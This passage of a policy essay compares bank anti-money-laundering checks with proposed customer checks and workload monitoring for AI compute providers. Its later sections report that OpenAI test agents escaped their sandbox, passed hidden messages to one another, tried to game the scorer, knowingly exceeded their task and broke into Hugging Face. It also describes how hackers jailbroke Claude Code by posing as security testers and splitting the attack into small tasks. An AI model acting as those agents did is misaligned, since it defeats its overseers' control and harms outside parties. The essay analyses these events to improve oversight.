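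In that arrangement the specialist owns the chips, but its customer is Microsoft, so it may never learn who is running a job in its building. Microsoft knows the final customer but doesn't operate the machines. A reseller adds another company to the chain. Banks face a similar problem when they handle payments for other banks' customers and have to rely on someone else's checks. The coalition pointed out that resellers guard their customer lists closely because a supplier that knew the customers could approach them directly. A law that made CoreWeave or a small reseller pass its customers' names to a hyperscaler would give the hyperscaler a list of potential customers. Sending the names to the government instead would avoid that, as would making the company that signs the contract with the final customer responsible for the check.

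The number of large customers may shrink even as the number of providers grows. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Epoch AI supposes that the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. Growth at that rate would soon cost more than the industry can spend. But if their share rises even half that far, a provider that turned one of them away would have few other customers large enough to take the chips.

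## What a bank can see and what a compute provider can see

A provider willing to lose a customer still needs evidence that something is wrong. Banks get much of their evidence from payment records. When Marlow Components pays a German supplier $40,000 for bearings, its bank records the payer, the recipient, the amount and the date. For transfers of $3,000 or more, American rules also require the bank to pass the payer's name, address and account number to the next bank. The bank can't see the bearings, so a false invoice may fool it. But if Marlow is moving the proceeds of a crime, the transfer can itself be money laundering, and the bank has a record of it.

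Orrin Labs' provider can see from its bill what type of chip Orrin rented, how many, for how many hours and in which data centre. Renting chips is harmless in itself. The concern is what Orrin builds with them, and the evidence of that is in its code and data, which the provider doesn't normally read. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for Llama 3 405B, Meta's openly released language model, which took 16,384 H100 chips and 54 days to train. That is 21.2 million chip-hours, almost the same as the 21.6 million on Orrin's bill. But the bill would look the same whether Orrin was training a similar language model, a model of proteins or a hundred small models.

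### What the provider can work out from outside

Providers know more than the bill alone would suggest. Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them in 2023 and 2024. They found roughly this division:

| Information | Examples | Does the provider normally have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card number, IP address | Yes |
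| Bill | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Readings from the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Readings from each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do |
| The job itself | Code, data, training settings | No |

Providers collect the technical readings to find faults and make their services run better. They could also use them for *workload classification*, which means inferring what kind of job a customer is running without reading the job's code or data.

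The method works because large training runs have an unusual rhythm. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then exchange results before any of them starts the next step. Each exchange produces a burst of traffic between the machines and a brief drop in power use, because the chips do less arithmetic while they communicate. This cycle repeats throughout the run, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts its length at about a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that keep thousands of chips at or near full power for several days to several months.

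Inference looks different because its load rises and falls at random as people send requests, and a popular service constantly exchanges data with the internet. A training cluster needs to communicate much less with the outside world once it has its data.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could use these signs by first listing its clusters that are large enough for frontier training. The list should be short because providers tend to specialise in a few kinds of hardware. The provider would then record known jobs on each type of cluster and use them to set cut-offs or train software to recognise similar jobs. When Orrin rented one of the clusters, it would declare what it planned to run. The software would compare the declaration with the readings, and staff would follow up if the result was unclear.

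### How well it works

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest of the recent tests on real hardware at Huawei Cloud, where they wanted to find out why customers' training jobs were running slowly. Customers kept the details of their jobs private, so the researchers looked only at which machines were exchanging data, how much and when. Their program treats any two chips that communicate as part of the same job, joins these pairs into groups, and then merges groups that share exactly the same set of machines. From one minute of traffic on a cluster of 2,880 chips, it identified 19 jobs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the customers, who were teams inside the company. In another test, on a 1,024-chip job, it reconstructed the timing of the training steps with an error of less than 0.3%.

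Network traffic helps a provider tell whether a customer ran one large job or many small ones, which the total on the bill doesn't show. If Orrin said it had trained a hundred small models, its provider could check from the traffic whether 10,000 chips had worked as one group. But the Huawei tests included only training jobs, so they don't show that a provider can tell training from inference by network traffic.

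Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether counters built into Nvidia chips can reveal training. Their software read nine values once a second, including power use, temperature and the amount of memory in use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs included training, some of it deliberately disguised, as well as inference and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their software classified 98.2% of the runs correctly as training or other work. It recognised 98.9% of the training but wrongly labelled 3.1% of the other work as training, which would produce many false alarms if nearly all jobs are innocent.

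The classifier also worked on chip models that were absent from its training data. When the researchers left all data from one chip model out of training and then tested the classifier on ordinary jobs running on that model, accuracy never fell below 99.4%. A provider might therefore not have to train a new classifier for each generation of chips.

The classifier, like a bank's monitoring software, produces a probability, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set the cut-off low and a provider to set it high to avoid bothering legitimate customers. A provider that earns billions of dollars from one developer has an even stronger reason to set it high, so a rule that left the choice to providers might achieve very little.

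Software counters are most useful to an independent provider, which controls the machines it rents out. A government would have less reason to trust readings that Google or Meta supplied about their own training, and two other tests looked at ways to do without such readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference.

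Fitting 10,000 of these probes for Orrin would be impractical, though an inspector could sample a few machines. Kimpson and colleagues tried a cheaper approach, using one meter to measure the power of a whole data centre. They looked for the one-second rhythm of training and tracked it as it drifted, since a single slow chip can delay all the others. Their method recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases, when the meter took at least two readings a second and the operator was not trying to hide anything.

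However, they tested it only on simulated power readings. In the simulation, one job made up 90% of the computing load, which might fit a campus built for a single developer but not a data centre with hundreds of customers. Because the meter detects a regular rhythm in the power readings, other work with a cycle similar to training's also sets it off.

Older results support this. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on more than 3,000 jobs from a university supercomputer, but they doubt that this would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers had run most of the jobs on only a few kinds of hardware. The same doubt applies to the newer tests. Rahman and Tajdari used no more than eight data-centre chips at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. None of these studies tried to separate training from inference on thousands of chips serving paying customers.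 The three 2026 tests also included disguised training. They detected most of it but sometimes missed the hardest disguises, so reliability against a determined customer remains unproven.

Classification can also intrude on customers' privacy, even if the provider never opens their files. Reading a chip's temperature once a second reveals almost nothing about the data inside, but more detailed measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover parts of a model's design and even text users had typed. A rule that allowed classification would have to specify how detailed the readings could be, as well as forbid the provider to open files.

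### The purpose of a job

Even with a perfect classifier, a provider could learn only that Orrin was training a very large model. It could not learn whether the model would help design vaccines or poisons, because the chips do the same arithmetic in both cases. Looking at the code might not settle the question either, since a model that finds security flaws in software is equally useful to the company that wants to fix them and to a hacker.

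Some of what a bank sees, such as Marlow's series of $9,500 cash deposits, is itself evidence of wrongdoing, even though the bank can't see the customer's intentions. Courts have also convicted many launderers, so banks know what past cases looked like. A compute provider has no comparable history of harmful training runs, and no reason to think harmful runs would look different from harmless ones.

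Egan and Heim suggest comparing a job with the customer's stated purpose, but this helps only if the statement is false. If a customer truthfully says "training a large language model", the provider will find no mismatch.

### When training looks like use

The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear, partly because of *reinforcement learning*, which developers use to improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, even though it is done to train the model.

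A rough calculation shows how much of such a job can look like ordinary use. Learning from a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as processing it once, because, as Rahman and Tajdari explain, working out how to adjust the weights takes twice as much as the initial pass. But chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text, since they spend more time waiting for data from memory. If they achieve 10% of their peak speed when generating attempts and 40% when learning from them, then

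share of chip time spent generating = (1 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.10 + 3 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 57%

If the developer learns from only one attempt in five, the share rises to 87%. These efficiencies are assumptions and vary from job to job, but a classifier might correctly label most of the chips in a training job as doing inference.

The provider would still have some clues, because a chatbot sends its answers to users over the internet, whereas here the output goes to other machines that adjust the weights. A classifier applied to the whole cluster might therefore do better than one applied to each chip separately. Kimpson and colleagues' method might do worse, because it depends on most of a data centre following the same rhythm.

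Reinforcement learning also complicates the count, because a threshold on training compute has to either include or exclude the generated attempts. In the example where the developer discards four attempts in five, leaving them out would exclude more than 60% of the operations. A similar problem arises when a developer uses one model to write training text for another. The provider sees a large inference job, and whether it counts as training depends on what the developer does with the text afterwards.

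Some inference deserves attention too, because a trained model can do more with more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that most proposals for monitoring chips concern training, and that nobody has yet developed a comprehensive way to govern compute used for inference. It also warns that classifying workloads will become harder if training and inference grow more alike. A rule based on a customer's total compute use would avoid many disputes over classification, since the provider bills for every chip-hour regardless of its purpose. But it would cover many more ordinary businesses, including any company with a popular enough chatbot.

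### Jobs that the provider cannot open

Cloud customers can already encrypt their files in storage and in transit. But a chip normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and someone who controls the machine might then be able to read it. *Confidential computing* prevents this by doing the work in a protected part of the hardware that the machine's owner can't look into. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell it, and Google promotes it for AI. All three also let customers keep their own encryption keys. When a customer uses these services, the provider is unable to read the job, rather than merely promising not to.

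Marlow has to tell its bank who will receive a payment, but Orrin's provider can rent out 10,000 chips without any access to the work they do. Encryption hides the code and data, which would hold any evidence of the job's purpose. The provider can still measure how much electricity the chips use, and it has to know how many to bill for.

But the same protected hardware might let Orrin prove some things about its work without revealing the rest, through a technique called *attestation*. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint, a short number that would change if anyone altered the program, and signs it with the key. An outsider who has a copy of the approved program can calculate its fingerprint, compare it with the signed one and check the signature.

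If a government required developers to test large models for their ability to help hackers, Orrin could run the government's test program on its model inside the protected hardware. The government would receive a score signed by the chip and a fingerprint of the model, so that it could later check that Orrin had released the same model it had tested. Neither the government nor the provider would see the weights. Everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the test would have to be good, but no one would have to take Orrin's word for the result. In 2024, though, Heim and colleagues thought that this still needed technical work.

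It is harder to prove that something did not happen. Orrin could show that it trained one model on approved data, but it might also have trained another. To rule that out, it would have to account for all its computing. If it produced signed records for 20 million of its 21.6 million chip-hours, the other 1.6 million would still allow about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens three times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes FlexHEG, a design that would verify such negative claims by accounting for compute, but it is still at an early stage.

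The provider's bill would be useful here even if every job were encrypted. Orrin's signed records show what it did with the chip-hours it chose to report, and the bill shows the total. Auditors use bank statements in much the same way, to check that a company's accounts haven't left anything out.

### Whether the state may make providers look inside

A government that didn't want to wait for this technology could order providers to inspect their customers' jobs. Lu argues in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that such an order might violate two parts of the US Constitution.

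The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the state. It doesn't stop a private company from searching files on its own machines and giving the police what it finds. But if the government compels the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and apply the constitutional limits. Lu compares this with the law on images of child sexual abuse. Online services must report the images they know about, but the law does not order them to search. When Google and Microsoft searched anyway, appeals courts accepted that they had done so for their own reasons, such as protecting their reputations. Lu thinks compute providers would find it hard to claim that they were searching for their own reasons, because there is no public sign that they currently examine the models their customers train.

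A customer would also have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encryption with locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a sign that the owner expects the contents to stay private. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is more like writing it in a foreign language, which gives it no special protection. Lu replies that a stranger can learn a language but can't guess a modern encryption key. She also cites later Supreme Court decisions that protected the contents of mobile phones and records of where their owners had been. Lu's conclusion is a reasonable prediction, but no court has yet ruled on encrypted AI training.

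Under the *third-party doctrine*, the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and, in 1979, to the telephone numbers a person had dialled, which the telephone company recorded for its own purposes. It did not apply it to what the person said on the calls. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of compute a customer bought, and the logs of its use, like the dialled numbers. She would treat the customer's encrypted code and data like the conversation.

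Workload classification falls somewhere between the two. If a provider's software flags Orrin's job but no employee looks at the job's files, government investigators may need a warrant to open them. In child-abuse cases, two federal appeals courts have held that such a review goes further than the company's own search and so needs a warrant, while two others have allowed it without one. Orrin would have a weaker objection if the provider passed on only the readings and the classifier's conclusion, since nobody would have opened the files.

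Lu's other argument concerns the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts allow the government to make companies disclose plain facts if the facts are undisputed and the burden is modest. "Orrin used 10,000 chips for 90 days" would probably meet that standard. A statement that Orrin's model could help hackers is closer to an opinion, and the provider might not know enough to form one. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft would have required reports that depended on this sort of judgement.

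To open encrypted jobs, a provider might also have to write software that defeats its own security. Lu considers this compelled speech, because courts have recognised some computer code as expression and the company would be undermining a promise to its customers. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to bypass the security on a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts settled the question.

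This part of Lu's case is less persuasive than her argument about searches. The appeals court that issued the best-known decision treating code as speech later withdrew it, and courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. A tool for unlocking a server looks mainly functional. She answers that the providers' encryption also expresses their views on privacy, but by that reasoning a company could gain constitutional protection for almost any product feature by advertising it.

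The usual reply to both arguments is that the government doesn't need a backdoor. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can determine a job's type and how much compute it used from information they mostly have already. Lu largely agrees, and recommends limiting compulsory reports to objective measures of use and transactional data such as names and payment details. She acknowledges that the scheme will be less useful to regulators if they receive less information.

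Billing data is enough for a rule that only requires identifying who uses a great deal of compute. It doesn't show whether a model might help with cyberattacks, which was the question in the 2024 draft. But once the government knows that Orrin is training a very large model, it can ask Orrin for test results, or seek a warrant if it suspects a crime. Orrin knows what it is building, while the provider would have to break encryption to find out.

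### The espionage campaign of 2025

A case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how much detection depends on which company is watching. Anthropic said that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that its model had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

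Anthropic discovered the campaign itself in mid-September. It investigated for about ten days, during which it closed the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities. Its evidence was what the hackers asked for and what the model did in response. The hackers claimed to work for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences, and they divided the attacks into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. The model also sent requests much faster than a human hacker could. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it monitors its products well, but the company plainly had access to the relevant conversations.

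The companies that rented chips to Anthropic could hardly have found the campaign. An identity check would have correctly confirmed that their customer was Anthropic, and they would have seen only a very large amount of inference, which they expected from a company that sells access to a chatbot. A bank that handles payments for another bank's customers is in a similar position, but it receives the names of the people paying.

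The scale of the attack wouldn't have helped compute providers detect it either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s by December 2025. If the hackers had kept 100 of those chips busy around the clock, which is purely a guess, they would have used less than 0.01% of the total. A workload classifier would have correctly labelled their requests as inference.

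Other cloud companies might have noticed signs of the attack. Hackers need servers from which to direct an attack, and a provider can sometimes recognise a server that is probing other organisations' computers. Companies that hosted the victims' systems might have seen unfamiliar logins or large transfers of data. Computer security teams routinely look for such activity, and they don't need to count FLOP to detect it. This kind of detection fits the abuse-deterrence programmes that the critics of the 2024 draft preferred.

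The case therefore supports Microsoft's view that the company that deals directly with a user should be the one to know that user. But Anthropic could watch the hackers only because they chose a model that runs on computers it controls. If they had rented chips and run an openly released model instead, no model company would have seen their requests. The compute provider would have dealt with the hackers directly, so its identity check would at least have applied to them. But it would still have seen only a small, unremarkable inference job and any connections that job made to the victims' computers.

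## Looking for rare harms that have not happened yet

A bank checking for money laundering looks for traces of a crime that has already happened. If the cash that Marlow Components deposits comes from selling drugs, the sales came before the deposit, and the police may reach Marlow through the dealers or their customers. Laundering trials are also common enough to give researchers cases to learn from. Jensen and Iosifidis describe how Colladon and Remondi analysed 33,670 transactions at an Italian factoring firm, a company that advances money to businesses against unpaid invoices. Colladon and Remondi knew whether each of 288 clients was connected to a laundering trial, so they could work out which payment patterns went with such a connection.

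Nobody has a list like that for compute. Egan and Heim worry about future models that help non-experts obtain biological weapons or that carry out sophisticated cyberattacks automatically. Orrin Labs might break no law while training such a model. The harm could come years later, through somebody who had never dealt with Orrin or its provider.

Export control is an exception, because renting chips to a prohibited company is itself the violation. The difficulty arises with the proposals' other purpose, preventing a catastrophe that has few or no precedents.

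### What banks' reports achieve

Even for a common crime with known cases, it is hard to tell how well reporting works. American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports.

Investigators seem to use only a small share of the suspicious activity reports that banks file. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, studied more than 640,000 reports from 2017 and found that about 4% led to any follow-up by law enforcement. The figure is old, and banks have an interest in showing that their work is wasted.

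The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has similar evidence on currency reports. It found that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Banks and other filers submitted roughly 167 million in those years by GAO's count, so agencies left nearly 160 million unopened in FinCEN's search system, though some agencies also keep copies in their own systems. Part of the reason is that the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. At the 2023 equivalent, $72,880, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports.

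According to FinCEN, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, found at least one bank report connected with the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. The investigators usually had a suspect already and used the reports to learn more. The 88.6% figure doesn't show that the reports made a difference, because anyone who handles a lot of cash will appear in some.

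FinCEN also surveyed the officials who search its database, and 91% of those who replied found the information valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns in a footnote that the low response rate may make the results less useful. Officials who find the database worthless presumably search it less often and may be less inclined to answer a survey about it.

None of these numbers measures how much crime the reports prevent. GAO said in 2024 that the government needed a consistent way to track the outcomes of its work against illicit finance. Law enforcement agencies usually don't record which reports helped them, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones were worth filing, according to MeriTalk's coverage of another GAO study. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* had already found in 2019 that banks received such feedback only irregularly. In May 2026, Anthony (2026), a critic of the regime at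 the libertarian Cato Institute, accused FinCEN of still withholding data that the law requires it to publish.

The reports may do more good than these figures suggest, because the figures don't count launderers who are deterred from using banks. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, by the staff of the 9/11 Commission, considers the regime "reasonably effective" against laundering for this reason. Most serious criminals know that it is dangerous to put large amounts of cash through an American bank, so they smuggle it across the border or split it among dozens of accounts, which is slower and costs more. This effect is plausible, but the staff did not measure it.

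### Three false alarms a year

The rarity of bad customers affects banks and compute providers differently. In an invented example, one customer in 1,000 is bad in any given year, and a check catches 90% of the bad customers but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. A medium-sized bank applies the check to a million customers, and compute providers apply it to 300 large ones.

| Illustrative figures for one year | Bank | Compute providers |
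|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| Bad customers | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Bad customers caught | 900 | 0.27 |
| Good customers wrongly flagged | 9,990 | 3 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 8% |

About eleven in twelve alarms are false, even though the check catches 90% of bad customers and flags only 1% of good ones, because good customers far outnumber bad ones. If only one customer in 4,400 were bad, just 2% of alarms would be correct, which is about what Jensen and Iosifidis' figure for false alarms in banking implies.

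The bank's officers have to review nearly 11,000 alarms, so they will spend only a few minutes on most of them. The compute providers have about three alarms, so an investigator could spend months on each one, reading the customer's accounts, visiting its offices and interviewing its engineers. A false alarm rate that overwhelms a bank is therefore no great burden on compute providers, as long as they don't suspend the customer while they investigate.

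With an average of only 0.3 bad customers a year, the providers would have none in about three years out of four. A useless check that picked 1% of customers at random would also raise three alarms a year, and nobody could tell from the record which check the providers were using. A statistician would need about 35 bad customers to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points, and at 0.3 a year it would take more than a century to see that many.

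A regulator could partly solve this problem with decoys. It could set up 35 front companies, have them try to rent large clusters, and count how many the providers turned away. This would show whether providers notice the tricks the regulator has thought of, but little about whether they would catch a real adversary, who would try to think of others.

Missing a bad customer also matters more for compute providers. The bank in the example misses 100 launderers a year, and the financial system survives. Even with a check that catches nine out of ten bad customers, the compute providers would have about a one in four chance of missing at least one over ten years, and that customer could cause a catastrophe.

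The figure of one in 1,000 is made up, and no one can measure the real one until there are cases to count. If it were one in 100,000, the providers would still investigate three innocent customers a year, but would come across a bad customer only about once in 330 years. Both figures are consistent with there having been no cases so far.

### The hijackers' bank accounts

Governments also want banks to detect terrorist financing, so banks have experience of looking for a rare future harm. Terrorist financing is a closer precedent for compute than money laundering is. A drug gang has more cash than it can explain, but a terrorist cell needs only modest sums, which may be lawful until someone uses them. The 9/11 Commission's staff cite an estimate of $10,000 for the bombing of two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. The attacks of September 2001 cost an estimated $400,000 to $500,000,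 of which about $300,000 passed through American bank accounts over nearly two years.

The hijackers opened those accounts in their real names. They received about $130,000 by wire from the United Arab Emirates and Germany, in amounts between $5,000 and $70,000, and brought in more as cash and traveller's cheques. They made large deposits and then many small withdrawals, as banks expect foreign students to do. One branch refused to cash a cheque for Marwan al-Shehhi because his identity documents gave different addresses, and the bank told its employees to watch the account for fraud, but nothing about the incident suggested terrorism. No bank filed a suspicious activity report on any of the hijackers, and the 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that, even with hindsight, none should have.

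Investigators then tried to work out what banks should look for. The FBI noticed that the hijackers had come to banks in groups, described themselves as students, spent heavily on flying lessons and airfares, and received wires from the Emirates. The staff thought this profile would help detect an identical plot, but that the next plot would look different. The New York Clearinghouse, a consortium of the largest banks, worked with government investigators for two years to develop a general profile before deciding it could not be done.

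Charities that raise money for terrorists were no easier to recognise. An Islamic organisation that collects small donations and wires them to a war zone may be paying for weapons or for food, and its bank sees the same transfers either way. The staff feared that banks without a reliable profile would rely on religion or ethnicity, which would be unfair to customers and would also fail, since nearly everyone they flagged would be innocent.

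Egan and Heim's scheme also has "high-risk" profiles, and the experience with terrorism suggests which of them might work. A provider can check whether a customer is on a sanctions list or wants far more compute than its rivals, but it could only guess which customers will one day misuse a model. Flagging customers whose directors have ties to a country of concern could easily turn into the kind of profiling that the staff warned against, particularly in an industry that employs researchers from all over the world.

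Banks could have been much more useful once the government had a name. By August 2001 American officials had reason to believe that two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, were in the United States. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until the day before the attacks. On 27 August al-Hazmi used his debit card to buy tickets for the flight they later hijacked. Bank records could have led the FBI to the two men and then, through shared addresses and accounts opened together, to three more hijackers on the same flight. But an agent would not have known which of several thousand banks to ask, and banks usually took a long time to answer a subpoena.

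Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made such a search practical. It lets the Treasury send banks a name and require them to report within two weeks whether they have a matching account. In one terrorism case the staff describe, investigators had found two accounts by ordinary methods, and the search found 19 more. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests, 58 of them about terrorism, to nearly 14,000 financial institutions and received 64,259 positive responses.

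The same search would be easier with compute, because a government could ask every large provider about a suspect in an afternoon. It could give providers a name without explaining where it came from, as the staff recommended for banks instead of showing bank employees secret intelligence. A provider would have to know its customers' real names and owners and be able to find the records quickly, but it wouldn't have to guess which customers are dangerous. The main benefit of an identity check may therefore come long after the customer has passed it, when somebody else has found a reason for suspicion, as the tax investigators' experience with bank reports also suggests.

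A later search may come too late for compute, because the customer may already have finished training and copied the weights. It also depends on good intelligence. In the FBI's international terrorism programme, 15.1% of active investigations had links to suspicious activity or currency reports, the lowest share of the five programmes FinCEN lists. The share was 47.6% in the programme on organised drug crime.

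The comparison with terrorism holds best for small jobs. A frontier training run costs far too much to go unnoticed among routine payments, but a 10^23 FLOP run costs about $190,000, less than the hijackers put through their American accounts. Lowering the threshold to cover such runs would give the government more names to search, but judging by the hijackers' case, a provider probably wouldn't spot the dangerous customer among them.

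### A break-in by an identified customer

Searching by name doesn't help against a danger that comes from a customer nobody suspects, or one that no person intended. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, was an example of both. The attackers were *AI agents* belonging to OpenAI. In these systems, a model works through a task by itself, running commands and acting on the results.

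According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible, and the agents seldom gave up. They found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal server and to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

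METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and went ahead anyway.

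The agents obtained passwords, private code and a limited amount of other internal data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected, and calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The break-in was serious but not catastrophic. Nobody had asked for it, so it doesn't fit the usual picture of misuse, in which a customer deliberately uses a tool to do harm.

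OpenAI's providers knew exactly who it was, so an identity check on it would have found nothing wrong. The agents also worked through other people's accounts. They used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and took over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. According to OpenAI, Modal's own defences held. If Modal had checked that customer's identity, it would have found a genuine customer who had done nothing wrong.

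Egan and Heim hoped that a rule of dealing only with legitimate legal entities would keep a rogue AI system from obtaining compute. The July agents did not test this, because they were not trying to copy themselves. But they gained use of someone else's computer without opening an account, which a check at account opening can't prevent.

Watching what the agents did worked better, though OpenAI was slow to act on what it saw.

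| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alarm led staff to a test in which agents were using the server to exchange messages and probe the network; the staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server; they repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
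| 17 July | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to its agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Banks usually struggle with false alarms, but these early alarms were correct. The people who handled them saw a security fault to repair, and those managing the response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. A better detector would not have helped much unless someone had the authority and willingness to stop the tests.

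Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, although the attack came from OpenAI's computers. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had discovered and stopped the attack. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

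### Duties on what a customer does

The government could instead impose duties on anyone who carries out a particular activity. It might require developers to test powerful models before release, report serious incidents or admit inspectors. All three requirements would have applied to OpenAI, no matter how well its compute providers knew it as a customer.

Tests measure what a model can do, which an identity check does not. They also produce evidence before anyone is harmed, so they don't depend on past cases. But the July attack began in this kind of test. Anyone who measures how well a model can break into computers has to let it try, with its safeguards weakened. A duty to test therefore needs rules on how to isolate the model during the test and who can stop it, or the duty will add to the danger it is supposed to reduce.

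The value of an incident report depends on when the developer must file it. Suppose the law had required OpenAI to report any case in which a model got round its isolation within 30 days of discovery, the normal limit for a bank's suspicious activity report. A report on the alarm of 27 June would have been due on 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended. With a three-day limit, it would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the law had required a report only after harm to an outsider, OpenAI could not have filed one before 20 July, because it did not know about the harm until then.

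An official who received the report on 30 June might have agreed with the staff on call that the test could continue. The duty to report might still have helped, because somebody at OpenAI would have had to connect the alarm with what another team had seen in May. A regulator could also compare reports from several companies and notice that their models were failing in the same way.

Defining a reportable incident is difficult. Few people in April 2026 would have thought to list agents leaving notes for one another on a software server. A broader definition, such as any attempt by a model to cheat on its task, would have covered the notes. But OpenAI says that most cheating consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. If developers had to report every shortcut, the regulator would soon accumulate unopened reports, as happened with the 160 million currency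 reports. A narrower definition, based on unauthorised access to a network or to another company's systems, would have covered the warnings that mattered here.

Incident reports would also give regulators more cases to learn from. The 300 compute customers in the invented example include only 0.3 bad ones a year, which is too few. OpenAI noticed three lesser episodes in the six weeks before the attack. If each of the five leading developers reported three a year, a regulator would have 15 cases a year, enough to see within a few years whether isolation was improving. It would still have to assume that whatever prevents small escapes also prevents large ones. A government also can't count on a long series of harmless failures. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it "might be the last one we get".

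The investigation that followed gives some idea of what an inspector could do. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them extremely long, and relied heavily on their own AI agents to get through them, although they often found those agents unreliable. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. They then put together a much more complete account of the attack, which no compute provider could have produced from outside.

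However, OpenAI invited METR, chose the period and the questions, and could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the quality of OpenAI's response. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where METR noted this in the report. But METR admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its judgements about drafting and redaction.

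Bank examiners don't depend on banks to invite them back. One reader of the report's LessWrong version proposed investigating serious AI incidents like air crashes, with a law requiring companies to submit to investigators who control their own findings. This makes sense for the leading developers, which are few enough for investigators to learn how each one works, but it would be expensive to apply to every company that runs an agent.

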